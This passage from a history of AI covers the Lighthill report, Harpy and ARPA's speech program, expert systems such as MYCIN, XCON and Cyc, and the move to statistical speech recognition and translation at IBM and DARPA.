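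McCarthy's main objection was that the three categories left out AI's own subject, the study of how problems can be solved, whether by a brain or a machine. Donald Michie, who had founded the Edinburgh group, argued similarly in his response. He compared experimental robots to wind tunnels. Aerodynamics, not the building of wind tunnels, links aircraft design to the study of birds, and he said AI was looking for its own equivalent of aerodynamics. Michie also complained that Lighthill had consulted none of the leading Americans and had visited Edinburgh without asking to see the robot work. Michie had a personal interest in the dispute because he wanted the PDP-10.

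Neither reply shows that category B was making good progress. After his, McCarthy added a section headed "Did We Deserve It?", complaining that too many researchers got a computer to do something new and never explained how the program worked. Pierce had made much the same complaint about speech recognition. Stuart Sutherland, the psychologist who defended category B at greatest length, thought Britain had little first-class basic AI research and advised against spending a large sum, such as £1 million, at once. He wanted a PDP-10 computer, five to seven years of generous support for anyone really good, and young researchers sent to train in America.

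The council could have followed that advice at modest cost. Instead, according to an overview added later to Lighthill and colleagues, the survey caused a "massive loss of confidence" that lasted almost a decade. Research continued, but the next attempt at a major British effort came only after a meeting in September 1982. Lighthill had based his survey on two months of reading and called it a "highly personal view" meant to help the council prepare for more specialized reports. It could support a refusal to expand quickly, but it was weak evidence for such a long loss of confidence.

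### Harpy meets its targets

The Pentagon's ARPA (renamed DARPA in 1972) took the opposite view of speech. In 1971 a study group under Allen Newell set five-year targets for speech systems. Almost nobody had then worked on connected speech, in which words run together without pauses. KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program* lists the contractors as Carnegie Mellon University and the companies BBN and SDC. Carnegie Mellon's Harpy system met the targets in 1976.

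| | Target set in 1971 | Harpy in 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1,000 words | 1,011 words |
| Speakers | many | three men and two women |
| Sentences misunderstood | under 10% | 5% |
| Computing per second of speech | about 300 million instructions | 28 million |

Lowerre (1976), in *The Harpy speech recognition system*, compared two earlier Carnegie Mellon programs, tested which of their design choices mattered, and combined the useful ones in Harpy. The program stored every sentence a user was allowed to say as a route through one large network of sounds. As speech came in, it scored how well the sounds matched each route and kept only the few best at every moment.

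Harpy's grammar allowed on average about 33 words at each point, so about 1.3 billion six-word sentences were possible. The program used a heuristic of the kind McCarthy meant: it followed only a few routes at a time. This kept the work growing roughly in line with the length of the sentence, but the program could drop the correct route early and never recover it.

ARPA nevertheless did not pay for a second five-year program. The usual explanation is that officials had hoped for a machine that could respond to a pilot's spoken commands, and felt cheated by one that recognized only sentences built to a fixed pattern. If so, they were objecting to the program's targets, because Newell's group had specified a restricted task and grammar from the start. The targets also left out things a military user would care about. Harpy took more than a minute to process one second of speech on its PDP-10,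 at a cost of about $5 a sentence, and its users asked it about documents on AI.

The contractors' systems weren't given the same test, either. BBN's system understood only 44% of its sentences, but its grammar allowed nearly 200 words at each point, compared with 33 for Harpy's. ARPA could see that Harpy had passed, but couldn't easily tell how much of the difference came from a better method and how much from an easier language, which it needed to know before paying for the next stage.

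### What each review could settle

ALPAC compared machine translation with the human translators whom agencies could hire instead, so the agencies could use its figures directly to choose between the two. ARPA measured whether speech systems performed as well as researchers had promised in 1971. Nobody had asked then whether a system that met those targets would be better than a keyboard.

Pierce and Lighthill argued mainly from principle, and each applied a true premise to more than it covered. Pierce's point about listening ruled out a machine that could handle all conversation, and Lighthill's arithmetic ruled out search without guidance. Neither argument ruled out Harpy, which restricted what people could say and discarded most of the possibilities as it searched. People had likewise applied the proofs about perceptrons, which covered a single layer, to every kind of network.

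Only ALPAC gave long-term research a budget separate from the product it advised the government to stop buying. Lighthill looked ahead 25 years, but he expected the field to split up and its middle to lose funding. ALPAC also indicated what evidence could reopen the question. Carroll wrote that his scale could show how close later machines came to human translators, and the committee said it would accept raw machine output if someone could demonstrate a worthwhile saving. A translation researcher in 1970 therefore knew what result would change a funder's mind, while a speech researcher at Bell Laboratories or a robot builder in Edinburgh had no such test to pass.

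## Expert systems rise and fail commercially, 1965 to 1995

Lighthill criticized Dendral because people had supplied its intelligence. Edward Feigenbaum and Joshua Lederberg, who had started Dendral at Stanford in the mid-1960s, saw the same fact as a reason to build more programs like it. They reasoned that if detailed knowledge of one subject helped a program more than general methods of reasoning did, researchers should interview specialists and type in what they knew. Companies began buying these expert systems in the early 1980s. By 1995 many of the firms that sold the tools and hardware for them had gone bankrupt or moved into other work, even though some of the programs had done their jobs well.

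### How MYCIN reached a conclusion

MYCIN advised doctors on which antibiotics to give a patient, often before the laboratory had identified the bacterium. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* traces the program to the early 1970s, when Edward Shortliffe, a Stanford medical student, began combining the medical knowledge of two physicians with the computer scientist Bruce Buchanan's ideas about AI. *Details of the Consultation System* (Shortliffe, 1976) describes a version with 200 rules, and by 1978 MYCIN had almost 500.

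van Melle (1978), in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, prints one of them, RULE036. If an organism is gram-negative (it reacts in a certain way to a standard stain), is shaped like a rod and grows without oxygen, there is "suggestive evidence (.6)" that it belongs to a group called bacteroides. The 0.6 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 for certainly false to 1 for certainly true.

Suppose the doctor is sure of the stain (1.0), fairly sure of the shape (0.8) and a little less sure about the oxygen (0.7). MYCIN takes the lowest of the three, 0.7, and multiplies it by the rule's 0.6 to get 0.42. If another rule supports the same organism with a strength of 0.3, MYCIN uses it to remove 30% of the remaining doubt:

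0.42 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.42) = 0.594.

MYCIN worked backward from a possible conclusion to the evidence for it. To decide whether an organism needed treatment, it tried RULE090, which required evidence of significant disease. RULE032 gave strong evidence of disease (0.9) if the blood sample came from a sterile source and the organism was not a contaminant. RULE039 gave weak evidence (0.4) that an organism in a blood sample was a contaminant if it was gram-positive and the laboratory had added penicillinase, an enzyme that breaks down penicillin. To apply RULE039, MYCIN prompted the doctor to enter whether the laboratory had added penicillinase. If the doctor typed WHY, the program displayed RULE039, and if the doctor typed WHY again, it displayed RULE032.

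### MYCIN against the specialists

An early evaluation of MYCIN was hard to interpret because the judges might have been biased for or against a computer. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) removed that problem. A physician who didn't know MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult cases of meningitis, an infection around the brain, from a county hospital's records. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from a written summary of each case. The human participants could consult any book and take as long as they liked. The treatment the patient had actually received was included as a tenth prescription for each case.

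Eight outside specialists then rated all 100 prescriptions, without knowing who had written them or that a program was involved.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable", out of 80 | Cases acceptable to most raters, out of 10 | Cases with a treatable infection left uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated Stanford specialist | 50 | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 | 7 | 0 |
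| Lowest-rated Stanford specialist | 34 | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN ranked first, but by only two ratings out of 80 over the best specialist. The statistical test showed that the ten prescribers were not all equally good, which is unsurprising because one was a student, but it did not establish that MYCIN was better than the specialists. The raters also disagreed. In one case, four of them would have given penicillin alone, as MYCIN did, and the other four called that unacceptable. These results suggest that MYCIN chose treatments about as well as Stanford's specialists when someone else had gathered the facts.

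Most raters accepted the prescriptions of the patients' own doctors in as many cases as they accepted MYCIN's, but the doctors used more drugs. They prescribed two or three drugs in eight cases, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough.

MYCIN's developers had already stopped work on it by the time these results came out. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, a chapter they wrote a few years later, explains that they expected doctors to reject it for mundane reasons. A doctor had to find a terminal, log on and answer 50 or 60 questions, many of them about lab results already stored on other Stanford computers. When the shared computer was busy, this could take up to an hour. Most doctors were also satisfied with how they already chose antibiotics. Two of the project's medical experts were also leaving Stanford, money for extending the rules was hard to find, and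 the computer scientists wanted to fix the design's flaws in a new program.

ONCOCIN helped doctors manage chemotherapy and replaced a form they already filled in by hand. It took five to seven minutes at a terminal and half an hour of training, and the Stanford cancer clinic began using it on a limited scale in 1981. ONCOCIN extended MYCIN's method of storing knowledge as rules, so MYCIN's absence from the wards is poor evidence against that method. It is more worrying that new antibiotics had made much of MYCIN's advice out of date within five years of the team's last work on it.

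### XCON and the cost of keeping up

Checking computer orders at Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) suited rules better than medicine did. DEC sold VAX computers as collections of parts, and customers often ordered parts that didn't work together or left out something essential. A typical system had about 90 parts, according to John McDermott's *The Formative Years*, and technical editors checked every order by hand. Several attempts to automate the job had failed before McDermott, of Carnegie Mellon University, wrote a rule-based program for it, first called R1 and then XCON.

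Polit, who worked on AI at DEC, described the company's experience with the expert system R1 in *R1 And Beyond* (1984). DEC received R1 in 1980 with about 750 rules. The engineers who took it over had no experience with expert systems and didn't know the language it was written in. They needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could maintain it themselves, by which time it had about 1,000 rules. By 1984, it had 2,500 rules and was checking orders for every VAX-11 that DEC made in the United States.

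By 1987 XCON had 6,200 rules, and about half of them changed every year. Wright (1993) cites a similar estimate from DEC, that 40–50% of the program's product knowledge changed annually. Changing half the rules meant 3,100 changes a year, or about 12 every working day. At the same rate, the original program would have needed fewer than two a day. Most of this work would have been necessary even if every rule had been correct when written, because DEC kept bringing out new products.

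DEC is usually said to have saved about $40 million a year with XCON and its related systems. That is DEC's own estimate, and DEC also sold computers to people who wanted to build expert systems. Polit gave no figure for savings, but he thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of such a system. DEC set up a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship to train enough people for maintenance. Better evidence of XCON's value than the company's estimate is that DEC then kept the program and developed a new programming language, RIME, in which to rewrite it. DEC evidently thought XCON was worth having but could no longer be maintained in the old way.

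### Getting knowledge in, and finding its edges

Upkeep was expensive partly because getting a specialist's knowledge into the program never became routine. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the MYCIN team's final assessment, calls this first step "the critical bottleneck in building expert systems". Specialists could easily say what was wrong with the program's answer to a particular case but found it harder to state general rules, so a "knowledge engineer" had to sit with them and translate. The team built tools to let doctors edit the rules themselves. These were probably adequate for very simple subjects, but doctors seemed to have less time for the editing as subjects became more complicated.

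When two specialists thought about a subject in different terms, no tool could reconcile their views, and the team's best solution was to put one person in charge as a "czar". The developers considered having a program read medical journals, but somebody would first have had to rewrite the articles in simplified English, which looked like as much work as writing the rules. They never tried learning rules from patients' records, because they didn't have the resources.

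Rules also turned out to be less independent than their designers had hoped. Van Melle wrote that people could add or change a rule without drastically affecting the others. But MYCIN ignored any conclusion whose certainty was not above 0.2, to avoid asking pointless questions. If two rules each supported an organism with a strength of 0.1, MYCIN combined them to get 0.19, so they had no effect. Adding a third rule of the same strength would push the total above 0.2, and all three would then count. Some members of the team therefore set each new certainty factor by comparing it with those of similar rules, but others argued that this should be unnecessary.

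The other general weakness was brittleness, the tendency of a program to do well on its own subject and fail absurdly just outside it. John McCarthy, who had defended AI against Lighthill, once told MYCIN that a sample of amniotic fluid, which surrounds a baby in the womb, had come from a male patient, and the program accepted it. The developers had included a rule that men are not pregnant, to prevent needless prompts about pregnancy, but no rule that would catch McCarthy's sample. They could have added one, though there is no obvious point at which such additions would stop.

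MYCIN also stored every kind of knowledge in the same format. The fact that streptomycin can cause deafness had the same form as a chance finding that left-handed patients at one hospital had more *E. coli* infections. A doctor would expect only the first to hold at another hospital, but the program could not distinguish them. The obvious remedy was to have programs reason from underlying causes. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) reported in *Expert Systems* that programs working from first principles were usually too slow for large practical problems, and that only researchers used them.

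### Why the market collapsed

The MYCIN team built EMYCIN, a version of the program without its medical rules, so that others could add their own rules. Wyatt, looking back on MYCIN, credits EMYCIN and the team's publications with encouraging widespread experiments in companies and universities in the early 1980s.

It is hard to establish how many of these experiments became useful products. In the post *AI memories*, a blogger recalls a United Airlines employee telling a small conference in 1984 that a system for pricing flights earned the company more than $100 million a year. The blogger assumed that he had misspoken. According to the same post, the standard demonstration by Teknowledge, a leading seller of expert-system tools, was a wine adviser with about 40 rules. In *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support* (1987), Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal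 called their program one of "a very few" rule-based expert systems ever to have become operational. The claim is striking because they made it at the height of a boom, though they had some reason to make their own work sound rare.

Sales of Lisp machines, which were computers designed to run LISP, also collapsed in 1987. They cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and by then ordinary workstations from companies such as Sun could run LISP well enough for much less money. The best-known makers were Lisp Machines Inc. and Symbolics, both founded by people from MIT. Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt that year and Symbolics followed in 1993. The collapse was not evidence against rule-based systems, because cheaper computers should have made expert systems more attractive, and neither MYCIN nor XCON had needed a Lisp machine.

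Japan's Fifth Generation project made a similar bet on hardware. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched it in 1982 and spent more than ¥50 billion over ten years on computers designed to draw logical conclusions quickly by using many processors at once. Promoters promised machines that could hold a conversation and translate between languages, but the conversing machines never appeared. The engineers did build working parallel computers, but industry didn't adopt them because general-purpose chips were improving faster than specialized designs. The project was a fair test of whether logical inference needed its own hardware, and it showed that it didn't. It provided much less evidence about whether a program with a few thousand rules from a specialist could do a specialist's job.

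The American program, Strategic Computing, began at DARPA in 1983 and spent about $1 billion in ten years. DARPA wanted a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system for managing naval battles. The vehicle's main difficulty was seeing the road, a skill no expert could have described in rules. In 1987 Jacob Schwartz took charge of DARPA's computing office, dismissed expert systems as clever programming and cut AI spending sharply. He was judging whether the work deserved money meant for basic research, and his decision was defensible because a clever program that saves money can find a commercial customer. DARPA-funded planning software later scheduled transport for American forces in the 1991 Gulf War. Officials, who had an interest in defending the spending, said the software had repaid everything DARPA had ever spent on AI.

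Of all these events, only the problems with upkeep and brittleness were evidence about the idea of writing down expert knowledge as rules, and they didn't refute it for every subject. They showed that how hard such rules are to use and maintain depends on how fast a subject changes and how much outside knowledge it draws on. A company in 1988 could sensibly have kept an expert system for a narrow, stable task while refusing to buy one for law, where a single court decision can make rules obsolete. The bankruptcies of hardware firms didn't show whether rules worked, so an investor would have been wrong to treat them as evidence against the idea.

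### Probabilities take over from certainty factors

Researchers meanwhile found a more basic fault in MYCIN's arithmetic. Its designers had chosen certainty factors because specialists couldn't supply all the numbers that a full calculation with probabilities seemed to need. *Major Lessons from This Work* explains that if certainty factors had been strictly about probability, a positive one would have approximated

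(*P*(*h*|*e*) − *P*(*h*)) / (1 − *P*(*h*)),

where *P*(*h*) is the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence and *P*(*h*|*e*) is its probability afterwards. This measures how far the evidence moves a belief, and leaves out where the belief started. Suppose a test result raises the probability of a common infection from 50% to 60%, and that of a rare one from 1% to 30%. The certainty factor is 0.20 for the common infection and 0.29 for the rare one. A program that ranks them by certainty factor puts the rare infection first, although it is only half as likely.

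Another weakness of the formula for combining rules is that it treats each rule as separate evidence. Thirteen rules with a strength of only 0.3 each bring a conclusion to 0.99, even if all thirteen reflect the same fact. The MYCIN team admitted that its theoretical justification for certainty factors had been flawed. It also found that experts needed only four or five levels of strength and that small changes in the numbers rarely mattered. These findings help explain why the program did so well in 1979 despite the faulty theory.

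In the 1980s, Judea Pearl of the University of California, Los Angeles, developed Bayesian networks, which made it practical to use proper probabilities. A Bayesian network, also called a belief network, is a diagram in which arrows connect facts that directly affect each other, usually from causes to effects. Each fact has a table giving its probability for every combination of values of the facts that point to it. Without such a diagram, 20 yes-or-no facts would require 2²⁰ − 1 probabilities, over a million. If no fact has more than three arrows pointing to it, the network needs at most 20 × 2³ = 160.

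The diagram also lets a program reason both from causes to effects and from effects to causes. A fever may come from an infection or from a reaction to a drug. If doctors confirm the drug reaction, a network automatically lowers the probability of an infection. In a system like MYCIN, a rule that inferred infection from fever would keep its full strength unless somebody had written an exception.

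David Heckerman and his colleagues compared the two approaches in Pathfinder, a system that diagnosed diseases of the lymph nodes from what a pathologist saw under the microscope. They tried several ways of combining one expert's knowledge, including certainty factors and naive Bayes, the method behind Graham's spam filter. Naive Bayes gave better diagnoses than certainty factors, even though it also treats each finding as separate evidence. A later version used a Bayesian network to represent the connections between findings. On 53 difficult cases, the expert rated its diagnoses 8.9 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.9 for naive Bayes. The expert had also supplied the knowledge, so the ratings mainly show how well each method reproduced that person's opinions. The comparison between methods is still informative, because the knowledge came from the same person each time.

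In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, Heckerman and Shortliffe concluded that belief networks overcome many of the limitations of certainty factors. Shortliffe had helped invent certainty factors, and it is fairly rare for a researcher to argue for replacing his own method.

Pathfinder's network still depended on an expert, who spent about 40 hours supplying some 14,000 probabilities. Learning from data got around the bottleneck more completely. A program can fill in a network's tables by counting cases, much as Graham counted words. Programs can also learn rules from data. Ross Quinlan wrote one called ID3 in the late 1970s after Donald Michie, the head of the Edinburgh group that Lighthill had criticized, set him a problem about chess endings. ID3 finds the question that best separates solved cases with different answers, splits the cases by it, and repeats this within each group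 until all the cases in a group have the same answer. The result is a tree of questions that people can read as if-then rules, though nobody had to write them. Speech researchers were already making the same move from writing down knowledge to counting examples.

### Cyc, the project that carried on

Douglas Lenat thought programs were brittle because they lacked common sense, and that somebody would have to write that knowledge down. His earlier programs, which used rules of thumb to make discoveries, had produced promising results and then stopped finding new ones. In 1984 he started the Cyc project at a research consortium in Texas, where employees began entering facts such as "a cat has four legs" in formal logic. Lenat expected that Cyc would eventually contain enough knowledge to learn the rest by reading.

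Cyc grew to about 30 million statements, which took about $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work. That is less than $7 a statement and about 60 statements per person per working day, so the bottleneck that held up MYCIN did not stop Cyc from growing. Lenat repeatedly forecast that Cyc would take over its own education, but it never did.

Cyc's supporters say it is valuable because people can inspect its reasoning. In 2023 Lenat and the psychologist Gary Marcus proposed combining it with language models, which write fluently but make things up. Proof checkers now do a related job for language models in mathematics. Critics judge Cyc by its original forecast. The machine learning researcher Pedro Domingos has called it a catastrophic failure because it needed endless additions and never learned to improve by itself. The critics are right about the forecast, and combining Cyc with language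 models would be a different project, in which something other than Cyc does the reading.

The cost averaged about $5 million a year over four decades, a reasonable price for finding out whether people can write down common sense by hand. But in 1986 Lenat estimated that completing Cyc would take about 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. The project used nearly six times that much labor, so a funder who held him to his estimate would have had grounds to stop much earlier.

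## Speech and language research turns to statistics, 1976 to 2005

When ARPA let its speech program end in 1976, a group at IBM had been working on speech recognition for four years with the company's own money. Frederick Jelinek, who led the group, recalled in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (2009) that IBM feared computers would soon be fast enough for every customer, and that somebody suggested speech recognition would use a lot of computing power. Jelinek had trained in information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over unreliable lines, and he treated speech as a message sent over such a line. Within thirty years his approach had displaced hand-written rules in most research on speech and translation.

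### Working back from the noise

Suppose somebody sends a sentence *e*, and a distorted version of it, *f*, arrives through a noisy channel. The receiver wants to find the most probable original. By Bayes' rule,

*P*(*e*|*f*) = *P*(*e*) × *P*(*f*|*e*) / *P*(*f*).

*P*(*f*) is the same for every possible original, so the receiver can ignore it and choose the *e* for which *P*(*e*) × *P*(*f*|*e*) is largest. The first factor, the language model, is the probability that someone would say *e*. The second is the probability that the channel would turn *e* into *f*. In speech recognition, *f* is the recording. In translation from French, *f* is the French sentence, which is treated as if the writer had thought of it in English and the channel had turned it into French.

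The table shows three possible English translations of *la chambre*, a phrase in a speech to the Canadian parliament. The 0.178 is the probability that *the* becomes *la*, which an IBM program learned from real text. The other numbers are invented.

| English candidate | *P*(*e*), in millionths | *P*(*f* given *e*) | Product, in millionths |
|---|---|---|---|
| the House | 400 | 0.178 × 0.4 = 0.0712 | 28.5 |
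| the room | 20 | 0.178 × 0.5 = 0.0890 | 1.8 |
| House the | 0.1 | 0.178 × 0.4 = 0.0712 | 0.007 |

The translation probabilities alone would favor *the room*. Adding the language model makes *the House* more probable, because members of parliament mention the House far more often than a room. The language model also rules out *House the*, which this simple channel model scores the same as *the House*.

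For speech, IBM calculated *P*(*f*|*e*) with hidden Markov models. The program cut a recording into hundredths of a second and labeled each piece with one of 200 symbols, according to how it sounded. Each word's model is a chain of states that represent the word's sounds in order. At each step the model either stays in its state or moves to the next one, and it produces a symbol, all with fixed probabilities. If a sound has one state and the chance of staying there is 0.9, the sound lasts a tenth of a second on average, but the model also allows for faster and slower speakers. The states are "hidden" because the program has only the symbols to work from. The probability of the recording is the sum of the probabilities of every route through the chain that could have produced those symbols. To train the models, the program repeatedly adjusted their probabilities to make a set of transcribed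 recordings more likely.

The language model was harder. A linguist on the team promised to "make a little grammar" and never did, so the group counted trigrams, which are sequences of three words. They estimated the probability of *House* after *in the* by dividing the number of times *in the House* occurred in a large collection of text by the number of times *in the* occurred. But most trigrams are rare. Berger, Brown and colleagues (1994), in *The Candide System for Machine Translation*, counted about 75 million different trigrams in IBM's training text, and 71% occurred only once. New text was therefore bound to contain trigrams that were not in the training text. To avoid giving these a probability of zero, the program mixed in the frequencies of word pairs and single words.

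A trigram model is a crude picture of English, but it captures a lot of word order. In *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation*, Brown, Cocke and colleagues (1990) scrambled 38 sentences of up to ten words and had a trigram model pick the most probable order for each. Ten words can be arranged in more than 3.6 million ways, but the model restored 24 of the sentences exactly and another eight with their meaning intact. The researchers had no doubt that it would have done worse on longer sentences.

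Researchers had given up on such statistics once before, in the late 1950s. Liberman (2010), in *Fred Jelinek*, attributes this largely to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who pointed out that neither "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" nor the same words in reverse had ever occurred. Chomsky concluded that any statistical model would have to treat the two alike, though only the first is grammatical. That is true of a model that only counts exact sequences, but one that also sorts words into classes can learn that adjectives usually come before nouns, and will prefer the first sentence. Brown and colleagues thought the real obstacles in 1950 had been computers 100,000 times slower than those of 1990 and a shortage of machine-readable text.

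By 1984 IBM's Tangora system could transcribe sentences from a 5,000-word vocabulary about as fast as people read them aloud. Users had to train it on their voice and pause after every word.

### DARPA sets everyone the same test

Pierce had complained that speech researchers had experiences instead of doing experiments. IBM's team ran competing methods on the same recordings and had a program score the results, which Liberman argues solved this problem. When Charles Wayne started a new speech program at DARPA in 1986, he applied the same rule to whole research groups. They all received the same training data, took the same test, and were ranked by a measure fixed in advance. In Liberman's account, DARPA's main aim at first was to convince skeptics that the new program wouldn't rely on glamour and deceit. Many researchers complained that the constant testing made them feel they were back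 in kindergarten.

The common task fixed a problem in ARPA's earlier program, whose contractors had tested their systems on different artificial languages. They had compared the languages' difficulty by the average number of words the grammar allowed at each point, which Jelinek calls a "false measure". His group replaced it with perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the average uncertainty in bits. If 33 words are possible and all are equally likely, the perplexity is 33. If one has a probability of 90% and the other 32 share the rest equally, it is only about 2, because the program can nearly always guess the word. Researchers can use perplexity to estimate how hard a test is, but they have little need to when every group transcribes the same recordings, because an easier language can't then explain why one group makes fewer errors.

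Shared tests also gave officials evidence that their funding was producing results. When Harpy met its targets in 1976, ARPA had no agreed next step to measure. Liberman writes that under Wayne's system, the record of gradual progress justified stable funding for decades, even though no product was yet widely used. He has a stake in this account because he directs the Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes shared data. According to ETHW's *Mark Yoffe Liberman*, the consortium has sent out more than 120,000 copies of its databases since it opened in 1992.

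The consortium's origin supports him, though. In 1987 Jelinek visited Jacob Schwartz, who distrusted the AI field's promises and was cutting DARPA's spending on it. Jelinek asked for a large public collection of American English. Schwartz was willing to pay for it and immediately told Wayne to organize it.

### Learning French from parliament

In 1987 IBM's group turned to translation. It extracted about three million pairs of matching sentences from the records of Canada's parliament, which Canadian law requires in both French and English. None of the researchers spoke French when they started. An anonymous reviewer for the 1988 COLING conference told them that "the crude force of computers is not science" and that everyone had recognized by 1950 that the statistical approach was mistaken. The conference proceedings nevertheless include the group's *A Statistical Approach to Language Translation*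 (1988), by Brown, Cocke and colleagues.

Nobody had marked which French word went with which English word, so the program had to work that out. Suppose it has two pairs of phrases, *the house* with *la maison* and *the flower* with *la fleur*. It starts by giving each English word an equal chance, 1/3, of becoming any of the three French words. In each pair, it divides the credit for each French word between the two English words in proportion to the current probabilities. Then it adds up the credit and uses the totals to recalculate the probabilities. *La* occurs with *the* twice and with *house* only once, so the probability that *the* becomes *la* rises to 1/2 after one pass and 3/5 after two. In the second pass, *house* gets a smaller share of the credit for *la* than for *maison*, and its probability of becoming *maison*, which rose from 1/3 to 1/2 in the first pass, rises to 4/7. Further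 passes bring both probabilities close to 1.

IBM's channel model also had probabilities for how many French words an English word produces and for where they go in the sentence. It learned that *not* usually becomes two words, *ne* and *pas*. It also learned a translation of *hear* that was correct for parliament but would be wrong almost anywhere else. It gave *bravo* a probability of 99.2%, because English-speaking members shout "Hear, hear!" where French speakers shout "Bravo!"

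In the 1990 test, the program translated 73 new sentences that used only common words. Brown and colleagues judged 35 of the translations (48%) reasonable, but only four matched the official translation exactly, and 27 were ungrammatical. Correcting the output took 60% fewer keystrokes than typing the translations from scratch. This figure overstates the practical benefit, because most of a translator's time goes into thinking. The translators ALPAC tested had been no faster on average at correcting machine output than at translating the text themselves.

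*The Mathematics of Statistical Machine Translation* (Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues, 1993) presents the method as five models of increasing complexity, each supplying the starting guesses for the next. Training them for IBM's full system, Candide, on 2.2 million sentence pairs took the equivalent of ten days on fifteen workstations.

### Candide against Systran

Starting in 1992, DARPA tested Candide every year against Systran, a commercial system that relied on rules and large hand-built dictionaries. *Evaluation in the ARPA Machine Translation Program* (White and O'Connell, 1994) describes the 1993 round, in which the programs translated 22 French news articles and eleven native English speakers judged the results. The judges rated fluency by how well-formed each English sentence was, without seeing a correct translation. They rated adequacy by how much of the meaning of an expert's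 translation was present. To test comprehension, they answered multiple-choice questions using only the machine's version. The maximum for each score is 1.

| | Systran 1992 | Candide 1992 | Systran 1993 | Candide 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 0.466 | 0.511 | 0.540 | 0.580 |
| Adequacy | 0.686 | 0.575 | 0.743 | 0.670 |
| Comprehension | not comparable | not comparable | 0.813 | 0.729 |

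Candide's translations were more fluent, but Systran's preserved more of the French text's meaning. The noisy-channel formula probably explains part of this difference, since its language model favors any sentence that sounds like English. Systran was the better choice for most readers, because getting the meaning wrong is worse than wording it clumsily. Both systems improved between the two rounds, so Systran's rule-based approach had not reached its limit either.

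In January 1994 DARPA invited many more systems that were already in regular use. White, O'Connell and O'Mara (1994), in *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies*, report that another commercial program, XLT, came first in French on all three measures. XLT scored 0.851 for comprehension and Candide 0.781, while Systran fell from first place the year before to last, with 0.684. Systran's fall suggests that the rankings depended a good deal on the articles and the judges, and the evaluators' analysis found that both affected the scores. On every measure in Spanish, the Pan American Health Organization's system, SPANAM, came first and Pangloss, a DARPA-funded system that used hand-built knowledge about the world, came last.

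By the August 1994 round, Candide was performing about as well as the mature systems in regular use. White (1995) concluded in *Approaches to Black Box MT Evaluation* that the systems with the most training did best, whether "training" meant processing millions of sentences or years of adding words to a dictionary. He asked to what extent, if any, the high scores came from a system's approach rather than the amount of knowledge built into it. The tests couldn't answer that because they scored only finished systems. In 1995, the results gave funders good reason to keep paying for statistical translation, which had caught up in about five years, but no evidence yet that it was better than rule-based translation.

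### Grammar as data

Jelinek's group never thought trigrams were enough and was "sure" that grammar would improve them. It wanted to learn the grammar from examples, so in 1987 it paid the University of Lancaster to make a treebank, a collection of sentences whose grammatical structure people have marked. Local housewives did the work, led by a high-school dropout. Jelinek preferred intelligent native speakers to linguists, wanted quantity more than precision, and expected the mistakes to cancel out. The University of Pennsylvania's Penn Treebank, which took much of its text from *The Wall Street Journal*, became the standard collection for American researchers.

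A treebank lets a parser, a program that finds the grammatical structure of a sentence, choose between possible structures. In "She saw the man with the telescope", either she or the man may have the telescope. A statistical parser counts how often each way of building a phrase occurs in the treebank, multiplies the resulting probabilities for each complete structure, and picks the most probable one. A committee organized by Ezra Black of IBM agreed on a measure called PARSEVAL, which compares the phrases a parser finds with the ones people marked, so parsing too became a common task.

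The people who marked up the sentences still supplied knowledge about language, but they did so one case at a time, and the program worked out the general pattern. This avoided the bottleneck that had held up MYCIN, since nobody had to state general rules.

### How the field changed its mind

Hall, Jurafsky and Manning (2008), in *Studying the History of Ideas Using Topic Models*, measured the shift in about 12,500 papers on computational linguistics. Their program grouped words that often occur together into 100 topics and estimated how much of each year's writing belonged to each topic. Probabilistic models started becoming more common in 1988, and statistical translation later overtook older approaches to translation. Of the ten 1988 papers most typical of the new topics, six were about speech or were written by people who had published on it. Research on meaning declined steeply between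 1978 and 2001. This work may simply have been harder to score in DARPA's contests, which had not shown that it was worthless.

In *Towards a Computational History of the ACL* (2012), Anderson, McFarland and Jurafsky tracked authors instead of words and found four periods. The second, from 1989 to 1994, coincides with the government's contests. In one series, programs filled in forms about events described in messages, and only researchers who entered the contest could attend the meetings. In another, programs answered spoken questions about flights. The contests brought new people into the field, many of whom later did probabilistic work. When the contests stopped, researchers largely stopped publishing on those subjects, which suggests that money had attracted them at least as much as results. Some of the surge in publications during the contests reflects which papers the archive collected,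 since it includes the proceedings of DARPA's own workshops.

Some people did change their minds. Bob Moore, who worked on formal grammars, says in Google Research's *Remembering Fred Jelinek* that he was sure the approach couldn't be useful when he first heard Jelinek speak in 1984. He gradually changed his mind, beginning about five years later, through meetings organized by DARPA and the field's main professional society. Kenneth Church's views changed more completely. In the late 1970s, Liberman suggested that Church add probabilities to the grammar in his MIT dissertation. Church responded by quoting a professor: "If you need to count higher than one, you've made a mistake." By 1988 he was publishing some of the best-known statistical work in the field.

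### Church's second thoughts

Two decades later, Church (2011) worried in *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* that his side had won too completely. He recalled that the statistical researchers had only wanted "a seat at the table", and said there was no longer much room for anything else. They had deliberately started with the easy problems, the "low hanging fruit", which he expected to run out. He thought students were not learning about the limits they would then face. Of three standard textbooks, none mentioned Pierce and only one mentioned Minsky and Papert's criticism of perceptrons.

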